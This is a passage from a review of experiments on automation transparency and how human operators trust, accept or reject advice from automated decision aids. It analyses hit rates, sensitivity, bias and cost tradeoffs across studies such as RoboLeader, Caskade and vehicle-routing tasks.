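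The six experiments omit some of the evidence, however. The four earlier ones all found higher sensitivity with more transparency, so they cannot include Bhaskara's 2021 experiment, in which sensitivity fell. The calculator experiment, which found no gain in accuracy, is evidently missing too. There may be good reasons to leave them out, since combining experiments makes most sense when their displays and procedures are alike. But the average is then an estimate for one family of displays, tested on students at one university, and not for transparency in vehicle control or transparency in general.

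### Why wrong advice gets through

The stable correct rejection rate is puzzling, because the designers built the fuller display to show people the aid's errors. Two opposite effects might explain this. The fuller display makes errors easier to find for people who compare the graph with the map, but it also gives people a finished calculation, so they have less reason to do their own. A student with the sparse display who works out the travel times alone will disagree with a wrong recommendation without looking for the aid's mistake. If some students catch more errors with the fuller display and others catch fewer, the average may hardly change.

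An operator who is unsure about a correct recommendation can look quickly at the graph, see that the aid has included the conditions on the path, and accept, which is the same decision a thorough check would lead to. When the recommendation is wrong, a quick look at the green outlines still leads the operator to accept it, and only a thorough check leads to the right decision.

Differences between people fit this explanation. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment that used the vehicle task with three degrees of transparency. More transparency improved accuracy for people who were good at keeping their attention on relevant information and away from distractions, but it did not benefit people who were poor at this. A display may therefore improve average performance without helping some operators.

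Lack of effort could be another cause, but telling people to try harder does not seem to help. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received feedback whenever their trust in the aid was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The feedback did not make their decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency. Participants may have ignored it, or checked more carefully without knowing what to look for. Training people to compare each number on the graph with the map would test the second possibility.

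People may also doubt their own ability. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that people can choose badly between their own answer and an automated aid's because they misjudge how likely the aid is to be right, or how likely they are to be right themselves. Someone who overrates the aid needs better information about its accuracy, whereas someone who underrates their own ability needs to know how well people usually do at the task. The fuller vehicle display gives information only about the aid.

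### Testing the charge of automation bias

Researchers sometimes describe the shift in c as increased automation bias, but some leaning towards agreement is sensible when most advice is correct. The signal detection model makes it possible to calculate how strong the leaning should be. If p is the share of advice that is correct, and accepting wrong advice costs L times as much as rejecting correct advice, the value of c with the lowest expected cost is

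c = ln[L(1 − p) / p] / d′

In the 2024 experiment, p was 0.75. If both mistakes cost the same, L is 1, and the best values of c are about −0.61 for the sparse display and −0.51 for the fuller one. The students averaged −0.25 and −0.39. They leaned towards agreeing, but not as much as they should have if their aim was to be right as often as possible, and the fuller display brought them closer to the best value. The calculation is approximate because it applies a simple model to averages over many people, but it does not support the claim that these students agreed too much by that standard.

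People can accept automated advice too rarely. Pharmer and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants had to avoid colliding with another ship. Participants did better when they followed the advice of an aid called Caskade, but they often refused when it recommended turning left in front of the other ship, because their instructions were to turn right and pass behind it. In two later experiments, Pharmer and colleagues built this rule into the aid's calculations and the scoring, and explained it in the instructions. Participants then followed the aid considerably more often. Because the advice and the scoring changed along with the explanation, it is unclear how much of the increase was due to transparency.

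The evidence for automation bias is stronger if one looks only at the wrong advice. The students in the 2024 experiment were right in about 83% of their practice missions without the aid, but they rejected only 72% or 73% of its wrong recommendations. Wrong advice seems to have caused some mistakes they would not have made alone. The true effect could be smaller, because the missions on which the aid erred may have been harder than the practice ones. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), students chose the right vehicle in 85% of missions without a recommendation and 89% with one, so the advice did more good than harm.

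This influence was present with both displays, and in the 2024 experiment the fuller display did not increase it. The aid had therefore introduced a bias that transparency failed to remove. The stronger criticism, that transparency itself caused the bias, fits only Bhaskara's 2021 experiment.

How worrying the remaining errors are depends partly on what people knew when they made them. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which people follow a system without looking at readily available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of that evidence. A student who never compares the graph with the map shows the weak form, which the article likens to negligence. The strong form occurs when a student sees that the aid has missed the rain, realises that this makes Plan A worse and still accepts the plan. The article considers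 the strong form more troubling because the operator has handed over a judgement that was theirs to make.

Measures of sensitivity and bias cannot distinguish these cases, because both students accept Plan A. The procedure that Gegoff and colleagues used in 2023 comes closer, because participants could accept Plan A while reporting that the aid's figures were inaccurate. When Plan A was wrong, that answer meant the participant had noticed a problem but accepted the plan anyway. The participant may still have honestly misjudged whether the error mattered.

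### When more agreement does harm

A designer has to know whether the correct advice people no longer reject is worth more than any additional wrong advice they accept. If rejecting a correct recommendation costs one unit, the expected cost of a recommendation is

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)FL

The first part is the cost of disuse and the second is the cost of misuse. If a new display raises the hit rate by ΔH and the acceptance of wrong advice by ΔF, it does harm overall when

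L > [p / (1 − p)] × (ΔH / ΔF)

In the 2024 experiment, the students accepted slightly less wrong advice with the fuller display, so on the averages it reduced costs whatever the value of L. The first of the 2025 experiments was less favourable. Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that the hit rate there rose from 88% to 92%, as it did, and that the true correct rejection rate fell from 72% to 67%. These are the costs for 100 recommendations:

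| | 2024, sparse | 2024, fuller | Illustration, sparse | Illustration, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 10.5 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 7.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 17.5 | 13.5 | 15.2 | 13.0 |
| Cost if accepting wrong advice costs 10 | 80.5 | 74.3 | 65.6 | 72.4 |

In the illustration, people make fewer mistakes with the fuller display, but it is the worse choice if accepting wrong advice does more than 3.2 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice. For a delivery drone, either mistake might waste ten minutes, so the fuller display would be better. For a vehicle carrying soldiers through a minefield, a wrong route could do thousands of times as much harm as an unnecessary detour.

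Even the favourable 2024 result is too imprecise to settle such a case. If the change in the correct rejection rate varied between students about as much as the rate itself did, the data would still be compatible with a true fall of 2.5 percentage points. The fuller display would then do more harm than good if accepting wrong advice were more than six times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. A finding of "no significant change" in the correct rejection rate may therefore be inadequate for jobs where accepting wrong advice is much the worse error, even if it is reassuring for others.

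The result also depends on how often the aid is right. With the same changes as in the illustration, the critical cost ratio is 7.2 for an aid that is right 90% of the time but only about 1.5 for one that is right 65% of the time. A display that is worth having in the conditions the aid was designed for could therefore become harmful in unfamiliar weather or terrain, where the aid makes more mistakes. Operators might become more careful, but only after they noticed those mistakes.

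Students using the fuller display in 2024 still accepted 27% of the wrong advice, so choosing the better of two displays does not make the work safe. If accepting wrong advice is ten times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the best value of c for those students under the model is about +0.56. At that value, they would have accepted only about 5% of the wrong advice but rejected about 30% of the correct advice. Making operators that cautious would take different instructions or incentives, or a second person to check the decision. With a display that helped them detect errors better, operators could reject as much wrong advice while rejecting less correct advice.

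## Whether transparency raises trust, and whether the trust is deserved

A display that makes operators trust automation more is an improvement only if the automation deserves the extra trust. Ideally, operators would trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one, and would trust either system's correct recommendations more than its wrong ones.

Designers often try to match people's overall trust to a system's overall reliability, but this achieves little if operators cannot tell good recommendations from bad. Suppose an aid is right 70% of the time, and an operator who cannot spot its mistakes accepts 70% of its recommendations to match. Out of 100, the operator accepts 49 correct recommendations and rejects 9 wrong ones, which makes 58 right decisions. Accepting everything would have produced 70. If r is the share of correct advice and the operator accepts a share a at random, the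 share of right decisions is

ra + (1 − r)(1 − a)

When r is above one half, this keeps rising until the operator accepts every recommendation. If wrong advice is dangerous enough, rejecting every recommendation may be better, but rejecting some at random is never better than the better of those two options. An operator gains from partial trust only by knowing which recommendations are more likely to be wrong.

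### What the averages show

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016), by Kristin Schaefer and colleagues, combined 164 comparisons from 30 studies. The average effect on trust was 0.48 for all factors and 0.53 for factors related to the automation. In 16 studies that reported correlations, trust had an average correlation of 0.41 with automation-related factors and 0.16 with human-related ones. These correlations correspond to about 17% and 3% of the variation in trust, so the automation's characteristics seem to matter more than the user's. But the automation-related average combines different system features, so it does not estimate the effect of transparency or feedback alone.

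The averages from Sargent and colleagues isolate the effect of transparency. Transparency raised trust more during recovery from failures than during routine work, but reduced errors less during recovery. The averages therefore don't show that trust rises most where transparency helps most.

### Varying reliability and transparency together

To find out whether a display helps people match their trust to a system's reliability, experimenters have to vary both the display and the reliability. If the display helps, the difference in trust between a reliable system and an unreliable one should be larger with the display than without it.

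Lehman (2019), in *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, tested this with 61 students, who searched pictures of terrain for tanks while using a joystick to keep a drifting marker on a target. An aid reported whether a tank was present and was right either 60% or 90% of the time. It gave zero, one or two reasons for its report, such as that traffic patterns resembled hostile movements.

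Students with the more reliable aid trusted it more, averaging 9.5 on a 12-point scale against 6.9 for the others. The reasons had no significant effect on trust with either aid. Lehman had told the students how reliable their aid had been in the past, so they could learn little more about its quality from the reasons. They could also check little of a line about traffic patterns against a picture of terrain.

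In a further analysis of later trials, trust seemed to fall as the aid gave more reasons (p = .034 for the trend). But the scores for two reasons came from the seventh block of trials, those for no reasons from the ninth, and those for one reason from the eleventh, so the trend could reflect the passage of time.

The weather experiments in Short's thesis distinguish errors that a display can reveal from errors it cannot. Students used fictitious forecasting services to advise a school on whether to close, which it should do if at least six inches of snow fell. The services' predictions led to the right decision either 70% or 90% of the time. One service gave only its forecast, while the other also showed the raw data, with icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure and a map of the storm and the wind.

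In the first experiment (202 students analysed), the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. In the second (161 students), the data agreed with the snow that later fell, so a student who understood the data could spot a wrong forecast. Students rated their trust from 1 to 6 after each forecast, after each outcome and after all ten forecasts from a service.

In both experiments, students trusted a forecast more when they saw it with the raw data. By the end of the ten forecasts, the data still raised trust only if it could reveal errors. Such data raised trust in the 70% reliable service by about 0.45 points but hardly changed trust in the 90% reliable one, so the difference in final trust between the two services shrank from about 0.84 points to 0.42.

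This need not mean worse calibration, because a poor forecaster is more useful, and may deserve more trust, when it shows data that lets people catch its mistakes. The students did follow forecasts less often when the data could reveal errors, even though they reported more trust. Short suggests that they trusted the data more and the forecast less, and a single question about trust in the forecast cannot separate the two.

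The raw data did not significantly improve accuracy in the second experiment and reduced it in the first. But the services with and without data also made different forecasts, which could have affected these results. Students were especially likely to go against a forecast of exactly six inches. For the 90% reliable service without data, one of the two six-inch forecasts was wrong, so students who went against that one were right. For the service with data, both six-inch forecasts were right. The 70% reliable services had a similar imbalance. Both experiments used the same forecasts, so comparing the experiments largely avoids this problem. The comparison suggests that data helped more when they could reveal errors than when they only repeated the forecast.

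Some of the students' confidence was clearly undeserved. Each student's two services were equally reliable, but 55% of students in the first experiment and 63% in the second thought the one with raw data was more accurate.

Short and Lehman also describe earlier experiments. In one by Kaltenbach and Dolgov, people ran a simulated coffee machine, and more information lowered their trust in an unreliable system without affecting their trust in a reliable one. Hussein and colleagues used a task with uncrewed vehicles, and Wright and colleagues had people monitor a team of soldiers. The table includes these experiments and the vehicle display experiment by Gegoff and colleagues.

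| Experiment | Reliability compared | Was trust higher with better automation? | Effect of transparency on that difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaltenbach and Dolgov (2017) | 65% and 95% | No overall difference | Widened it on one of two questionnaires |
| Hussein and colleagues (2020) | 70% and 90% | Yes | No reliable change |
| Wright and colleagues (2020) | 67% and 100% | Yes | No reliable change |
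| Gegoff and colleagues | 65% and 90% | Yes | Narrowed it |
| Lehman | 60% and 90% | Yes | No reliable change |
| Short, first experiment, final trust | 70% and 90% | Yes | No reliable change |
| Short, second experiment, final trust | 70% and 90% | Yes | Narrowed it |

People can therefore usually tell good automation from poor, but transparency seldom helps them do so. Gegoff and colleagues found that transparency narrowed the difference in trust between the more and less reliable aids. That narrowing is partly justified, because people also used the less reliable aid better with the fuller display. Transparency widened the difference in only one experiment in the table, and on only one of its two questionnaires.

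### A rise in trust with nothing to judge it by

Many experiments on transparency and trust do not vary the automation's reliability, so they can show that trust changed but not whether it should have. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students watched a simulated robot travelling with soldiers. One group of 15 saw only the robot's status, such as its battery level. A second group also saw the hazards and favourable areas that affected the robot, which the study treated as its reasoning. A third group saw all this plus the robot's predicted status and the uncertainty about its surroundings.

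Students completed an 11-item trust questionnaire before and after the task. The average score rose by 3.5 points in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7, and fell by one or two points in the others. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = .045), and comparisons between individual groups were not significant. A second questionnaire, also completed before and after the task, did not show the pattern (p = .68). Boyce and colleagues consider the experiment better suited as a pilot study because the groups were so small.

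The students only watched the robot and answered questions about it. They had no advice to accept or reject, so the rise in trust could neither help nor harm them. Other results on trust are mixed. Mercado and colleagues reported in 2016 that trust rose with transparency, but among the Army aviators, trust depended on the handoff method and transparency had no reliable effect.

### When reasons make people easier to mislead

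*(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations* (Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the strongest evidence that a visible rationale can do harm. In an online experiment, 90 people used what they believed was an AI system to choose the faster of two routes on a map. On each of 19 maps, the system recommended leaving the original route because of a disruption. Fifteen recommendations were correct. The other four were wrong because the disruption was not on the original route.

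In one condition, the system gave only a recommendation. In the other, it also gave the cause of the disruption, such as an accident or snowfall, and the purpose of the detour, such as avoiding a traffic jam. Participants were told to decide quickly but had no time limit, and they received no feedback.

People who saw reasons accepted wrong recommendations about 25 percentage points more often than those who did not (a median of two out of four, compared with one). They also accepted correct recommendations about five points less often, so they were worse at telling right advice from wrong, not simply more willing to agree.

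Harbarth and colleagues offer several explanations. The reasons may have drawn attention to the kind of disruption and away from its location, which people had to check. The text was also some distance from the map, so people had to divide their attention. Or the reasons may have made the advice sound plausible, while people who weren't given reasons had to study the map. The experiment did not measure attention, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

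Students using the Australian vehicle display could compare the aid's figures with the map, but in this experiment, knowing that an accident had happened did not help anyone see whether it was on the route. The harm may therefore be limited to reasons that people cannot use to check the advice. The experiment also had only four wrong recommendations, unpaid volunteers and no consequences for mistakes, so the size of the harm it found is a poor guide to what professionals would do.

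The participants' own reports did not reveal that they were accepting wrong advice. On a questionnaire about their tendency towards complacency, people who had seen reasons scored slightly lower than the others, mainly because they were less inclined to delegate work to AI. Neither part of the questionnaire correlated with how often people accepted wrong advice. About 88% of all participants said they had not trusted the system blindly.

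In the vehicle task in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, warning people about trusting the aid too much did not improve their decisions. A person who heeds such a warning still has to work out which recommendation is wrong. The fuller display in the same experiment raised trust and also made people faster and more accurate, so the extra trust had some basis.

### Adjusting the display to the operator

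Engineers could change the display as the operator's trust changes, rather than look for one display that always produces the right amount of trust. Akash, McMahon and colleagues built a system that does this (*Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, 2020). It estimates trust and workload from the operator's behaviour, because an operator cannot fill in a questionnaire before every decision.

In their task, people searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen, after a robot had surveyed each building and recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. Gunmen were present half the time and the robot was right 70% of the time. The simplest of three displays showed the robot's report and recommendation, the middle one added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected, and the fullest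 added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The model works in four steps:

1. It treats trust and workload as hidden states, each either low or high. It assumes that trust affects only whether a person agrees with the robot, and that workload affects only how long the person takes to respond.
2. It estimates how likely people are to move between these states. The chances depend on what the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right and which display people see. Akash and colleagues estimated them from 196 people who had used all three displays.
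3. After each response, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each state.
4. It chooses the display with the best expected reward over the current and later decisions.

The estimates show how closely the model's "trust" resembles agreement. A person in the high-trust state agrees with the robot 97.9% of the time, and a person in the low-trust state agrees only 0.3% of the time. If the system initially considers the two states equally likely and the person agrees once, the probability that the person was in the high-trust state becomes

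0.979 / (0.979 + 0.003) ≈ 0.997

The reward has a part for decisions and a part for speed:

R = ζR_T + (1 − ζ)R_W

R_T is the negative of the expected search time, including any injury, and R_W is the negative of the expected response time. The weight ζ determines how much good decisions matter relative to fast ones. The expected search times below follow from the rules of the task, for someone who knows only the robot's recommendation:

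| Robot recommends | Follow the advice | Reject the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 9 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Heavy armour | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |

People with no other information should always wear heavy armour, so more trust is useful only when the robot recommends heavy armour. The system therefore tries to increase trust then, and to prevent too much trust when the robot recommends light armour. With equal weight on decisions and speed, the system never shows the thermal images, because they take too long to examine. With a weight of 0.91 or 0.95 on decisions, it shows them when a person is very likely to be in the high-trust state.

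Akash and colleagues tested the system on two further groups, with 100 and 97 people in the analysis. Decision quality and speed both fell between those for the simplest and fullest displays. People made the best decisions when they always had the thermal images, but they took longer. Changing the weight let the designers choose how to balance decision quality against speed.

This gives useful control over the tradeoff, but it does not show that responding to people's trust improved the result. A system that switched displays at random might also have produced results between the two extremes. A fairer test would compare the adaptive system with one that switched at random but showed the thermal images equally often.

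The model also leaves out much of the benefit of transparency. In its reward calculation, a person with a given level of trust is as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a correct one of the same type, but thermal images are valuable because they help people tell the two apart. In signal detection terms, the model represents changes in how often people agree but not in their sensitivity, so it probably undervalues the fullest display.

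The model makes other strong assumptions. It uses the same probabilities for everyone and assumes that trust and workload do not affect each other. It was trained on missions in which the display stayed the same, although the finished system could change the display from one building to the next. It also treats a slow response as a sign of high workload, but the person may only be examining the images carefully.

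### What trust questionnaires can tell

Questionnaires, by contrast, measure people's attitudes but not what they do. In Lehman's experiment, students' trust in the aid had a correlation of 0.60 with how often they agreed with it. Students could also hand the tank search over to the aid for the rest of a block, but trust had a correlation of only 0.14 with how often they did so. Only 26 of the 61 students ever handed it over, and students tended to keep control even when the aid was very reliable and they were running out of time. A trust score can therefore help predict how often people agree with an aid but be almost no help in predicting how often they hand a task over to it.

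High workload may further weaken the connection between trust and use. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues in which trust predicted people's use of automation better when their workload was low. Trust ratings collected in a quiet laboratory may therefore be a poor guide to whether busy operators will use automation.

Questionnaires are still useful for finding out what people believe about a system, especially if the questions have correct answers. Nobody can say whether a forecaster that is right 70% of the time deserves a trust rating of 3 or 4 out of 6, but Short also asked students how often the forecasts had been wrong, which can be checked. Students with 70% reliable services estimated an error rate of about 32%, close to the true 30%, while those with 90% reliable services estimated 16% to 18%, well above the true 10%.

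Short asked about each student's two services together, so these answers cannot show whether the raw data improved the estimates. Asking about each service separately would show whether transparency corrects people's beliefs about reliability. Experimenters would still need to record how often people accept correct and wrong recommendations, because someone who knows that an aid is wrong 30% of the time may not know which recommendations are wrong.

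## Which information about reasoning, plans and outcomes helps, and how much

Designers can show an aid's reasons without its predictions, or its predictions without any warning of uncertainty. Most experimenters have added these in a fixed order, so their results show how much each addition improves on the previous display, not how much it would help alone. Adding reasons has usually produced the largest gain. Predictions and uncertainty have added less, and in one experiment a single extra detail reversed most of the gain from reasons.

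### Adding information in steps

Three of the experiments that Bhaskara reviewed built up their displays this way. In two of them, by Mercado and colleagues and by Stowers and colleagues, participants directed uncrewed vehicles and chose between an aid's Plan A and Plan B. They first received four intelligence messages, two of them relevant, so they could judge the plans on more than the aid's own account.

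Mercado's simplest display showed only the basic plan. The second added the factors behind the recommendation, such as speed and coverage, in a text box and in a wheel whose wedges varied in size and colour. The third added uncertainty, using see-through wedges and vehicle icons, and messages like the one about fog quoted earlier. Participants accepted about 76% of the correct recommendations with the basic plan, 87% with reasons and 89% with uncertainty as well. The difference between 87% and 89% was not significant. Response times and workload did not change.

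Stowers and colleagues started with a display that gave reasons, then added predictions of how each plan would do on time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, and finally added uncertainty. The uncertainty messages also included the assumption the aid had made about what it did not know, such as "The agent assumes that the man will be found quickly". People accepted correct advice least often with reasons alone and most often with all three kinds of information, but Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the differences were significant.

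Participants in the experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues watched the supply-carrying robot deal with obstacles, looked out for a target and answered questions about the robot, but did not choose between plans. Icons showed the robot's reasons, and one, two or three red blocks showed whether it predicted low, moderate or high resource use. See-through blocks showed uncertainty, so one solid and one see-through block meant that predicted use was low but might turn out moderate. Response times and workload again did not change.

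| Information added | Effect on decisions or awareness | Effect on trust and usability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Mercado: correct advice accepted 11 points more often | Selkowitz: trust rose |
| Predicted outcomes | Selkowitz: awareness better with reasons and predictions | No consistent finding |
| Uncertainty | Mercado: two points more, not significant. Selkowitz: awareness no longer better | Mercado: trust and usability rose. Selkowitz: no further rise in trust. Stowers: usability fell |

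In Mercado's study, uncertainty information had less room to help than reasons because it was added second, when participants already accepted 87% of correct advice and could improve by only 13 points. Adding reasons had removed 11 of the 24 points between participants and a perfect score, or 46%. Adding uncertainty removed two of the remaining 13, or 15%. Reasons therefore still helped more after allowing for the order, though by a smaller ratio.

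The loss of awareness in Selkowitz's experiment has at least two possible causes. The extra symbols may have confused people. They also turned a single prediction into a range, which makes a question about the robot's future harder to answer, so scores could fall even if people understood the robot equally well. Clutter may explain part of the disagreement about usability, because Stowers and colleagues added their uncertainty messages to a display that already contained predictions, while Mercado and colleagues did not.

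### RoboLeader and the age of a report

Mercado's acceptance rates concern correct advice. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments that show more clearly how reasons affect people's responses to wrong advice. Participants led a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town. On each of three missions, an automated assistant called RoboLeader recommended six detours from the planned route. Twelve of the 18 recommendations were right. Icons on a map marked possible hazards, and messages from a commander confirmed a hazard or reported that it had cleared. Participants were supposed to reject the detour if the hazard had cleared. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered the commander's questions, which tested their awareness.

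One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog or a possible roadside bomb. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one, four or six hours. Each experiment had 20 people per group. The simulation paused while participants decided, so reading the longer messages did not take time from the other tasks.

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the planned route, and the researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed hazards on both routes. The values of d′ and c below are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

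| | Recommendation only | With reason | With reason and age |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Wrong advice accepted, of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct advice rejected, of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Bias, c | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
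| Wrong advice accepted, of 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Correct advice rejected, of 12 | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Bias, c | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Trust (12 to 84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |

In the first RoboLeader experiment, giving reasons cut the acceptance of wrong advice from 54% to 19% (p = .001) without a significant increase in rejections of correct advice. In the Australian vehicle experiments, the gain usually came from participants accepting correct advice more often. RoboLeader's participants already accepted 93% of correct advice without reasons, so that rate had little room to rise.

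Stating the reason gave participants little new information, because the map showed the hazard's icon in every group. It may have helped by telling them which claim to check. A participant who read that fog was the reason for a detour could look for a message about fog, while one who read only that RoboLeader recommended a detour had to recall that one of many messages, some meant for other units, had removed the need for it.

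Adding the age of the report undid about 70% of this improvement. Workload did not rise, although Wright and colleagues had predicted that so much information would overload people. If anything, participants in this group rated time pressure and frustration lower. Wright and colleagues think the age made the reason ambiguous. They had not told participants how to use the age, and a six-hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog had lifted or that it was persistent.

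Participants who were unsure had a good reason to accept the advice to detour. The detour was at least as safe as the planned route, so taking it needlessly would only delay a real convoy a little, while wrongly staying on the planned route could lead it over a bomb. The scoring treated the two mistakes as equally bad. Wright and colleagues count every acceptance of wrong advice as complacent behaviour, but some participants may have accepted it out of caution.

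The group that used RoboLeader best gave it the lowest trust ratings. The group that also saw the age of the report trusted it significantly more (p = .029) and followed more of its wrong advice, even though it was more aware of its surroundings. Scores for predicting what would happen next tended to rise with each addition of information (p = .041 for the trend). Wright and colleagues suspect that the participants who saw the report's age watched their surroundings at the expense of the route decisions.

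The gain from reasons also varied between people. Among participants given reasons, those who were good at mentally rotating objects chose better routes than those who were not. In the other groups, both did about equally well.

### Adding the other route to the map

In the second experiment, the map showed one piece of information about the planned route and two about the detour. RoboLeader's reasons now covered every icon and included the weight it had given each. Neither the reasons nor the age of the report significantly affected how often people accepted wrong advice, rejected correct advice or chose the right route.

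Counting only the wrong recommendations people accepted would overstate the benefit of the richer map. With no reasons on the screen, people accepted an average of 1.00 wrong recommendation, down from 3.25 in the first experiment, but they rejected 3.75 correct ones, up from 0.85. Their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones (sensitivity) hardly changed, while their bias moved from accepting to rejecting. They made slightly fewer right decisions overall (13.2 of 18, compared with 14.1), but the difference was not significant.

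Wright and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People had to decide each time whether to reject the detour, and the map now gave them more facts about it than about the planned route, and so more possible reasons to reject it. They urge caution about comparing the two experiments, partly because RoboLeader's explanations also became more detailed. The result still matters to designers because the amount of information they show about each option can make operators more or less inclined to agree with advice, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

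Giving people reasons did not correct this leaning, although the reasons could have shown them why the hazards on the detour mattered less. The leaning remained even though people with reasons took about 1.7 seconds longer over each decision (p = .094). People with the fullest display, which included the age of the report, also spotted fewer threats in the camera feeds, about 40 compared with 45 and 48 in the other groups.

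### Reasons without a recommendation

The experiments with RoboLeader paired every reason with a recommendation, and having a recommendation may discourage people from studying the reasons. Gegoff and colleagues separated the two in their 2025 experiment with the vehicle task. Each of 142 students did 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, with up to a minute per mission. One group saw no additional information. A second saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the aid had calculated them. After each mission, students in the second and third groups said whether the aid's figures were accurate.

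Recommendations raised the share of correct decisions by four percentage points, although the aid was right on only 82.5% of missions. The additional information had no significant effect on accuracy overall. When students had a recommendation, those with the information did better by about half a standard deviation, or four to five percentage points. Without a recommendation, the gain was at most about two points and not significant.

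The experiment by Gegoff and colleagues does not establish that reasons help only when people also have a recommendation. They tested directly whether the effect of the information depended on the recommendation, and the result was not significant (p = .28). One comparison can reach significance and another miss it even when the two effects are the same size.

The students seemed to examine the aid's figures slightly more carefully when it gave no recommendation. They judged correctly whether the figures were accurate on 94% of missions without a recommendation and 93% with one (p = .04). This result only weakly supports some theorists' claim that recommendations make people stop thinking, and the one-point loss is smaller than the four-point gain in correct decisions.

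Students in the "no recommendation" missions could also work out which vehicle the aid would have recommended from its final scores and the weights. To hide the recommendation completely, experimenters would have to show the conditions affecting each vehicle without the totals.

The comparison between the two fuller displays gives designers more practical help:

| | Final scores only | Scores and calculation |
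|---|---|---|
| Time taken for a right decision | 19.9 seconds | 15.7 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 59.3 | 52.9 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 57.4 | 62.6 |

All four differences were significant, but accuracy did not differ significantly. Students had more to read on the second display but less to work out. In the earlier example of the miscalculated storm, they could compare the aid's adjustment with the map instead of recalculating the total. This is evidence against measuring a display's burden by how much information it shows.

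### Explaining the aid in advance

Before they start work, operators can also learn how an aid's recommendations are calculated, which takes none of their attention later. In the first experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, the collision-avoidance aid Caskade gave each possible turn three penalties between 0 and 1, for passing too close to the other ship, straying from the course, and breaking the rule to turn right and pass behind. It recommended the turn with the lower total.

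Suppose a right turn has penalties of 0.9, 0.5 and 0, and a left turn has penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The totals are 1.4 and 1.3, so Caskade recommends turning left. The instructions described the three factors but not the formula, but a student who sees this recommendation can still infer that Caskade took the rule into account and that safety and efficiency outweighed it. Without the explanation, the student might think that Caskade does not account for the rule.

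The 72 students followed 72% of Caskade's correct recommendations to turn, and 61% of the correct recommendations to turn left. How much the explanation helped is much less clear. Pharmer and colleagues compare these results with the earlier Caskade study, but they give that study's rate for left turns as 63% in one place and 48% in another. The new rate for left turns is therefore either 13 percentage points higher than the earlier one or two points lower.

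The results for wrong advice are more encouraging. Students followed 68% of it, compared with 85% in the earlier study. But the new study changed more than the explanation and used different students, so it is weak evidence that explaining in advance helps, although the idea is reasonable.

In the second experiment, all 56 students received the explanation in advance, and half also saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation as a percentage. Showing the percentage did not significantly change how often students followed correct or wrong advice. The live display contained no reasons, so the experiment did not compare two ways of giving the same reasons.

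To make that comparison, experimenters could describe the three factors to one group in advance and show another group the three penalties beside each recommendation. Only the second group could notice if Caskade misjudged a distance on one occasion. An advance explanation is better suited to recurring faults, because an operator needs to be told only once that an aid always ignores fog to know when to distrust it.

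### Decisions that unfold over time

Participants in the hostile-ship experiment by Patton and colleagues gathered evidence as they went and decided when they had enough, whereas in most of these tasks people receive the evidence and then make one decision. They moved their own ship one step at a time and watched how six others responded. One of the six was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by moving closer or shadowed it by copying its moves. All the ships departed from their usual pattern about a quarter of the time.

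From the sixth move, the aid highlighted the ship it rated most suspicious. Half the participants also saw a sentence explaining why, for example that ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

Such a count can be very informative. Suppose a shadowing ship copies a move 75% of the time and an innocent ship happens to make the same move 25% of the time. Each match is then three times as likely if the ship is shadowing, and each mismatch is three times as likely if it is innocent. After m matches in n moves, the evidence favours shadowing by a factor of

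3^m × (1/3)^(n − m) = 3^(2m − n)

For 13 matches in 15 moves, the factor is 3¹¹, or about 177,000, but for 8 matches in 15 it is 3. The real task was less simple because innocent ships did not move at random, but the same principle applies. The highlight looked the same whether the evidence was overwhelming or weak. Only the sentence showed the difference, which could have helped people decide whether to keep looking.

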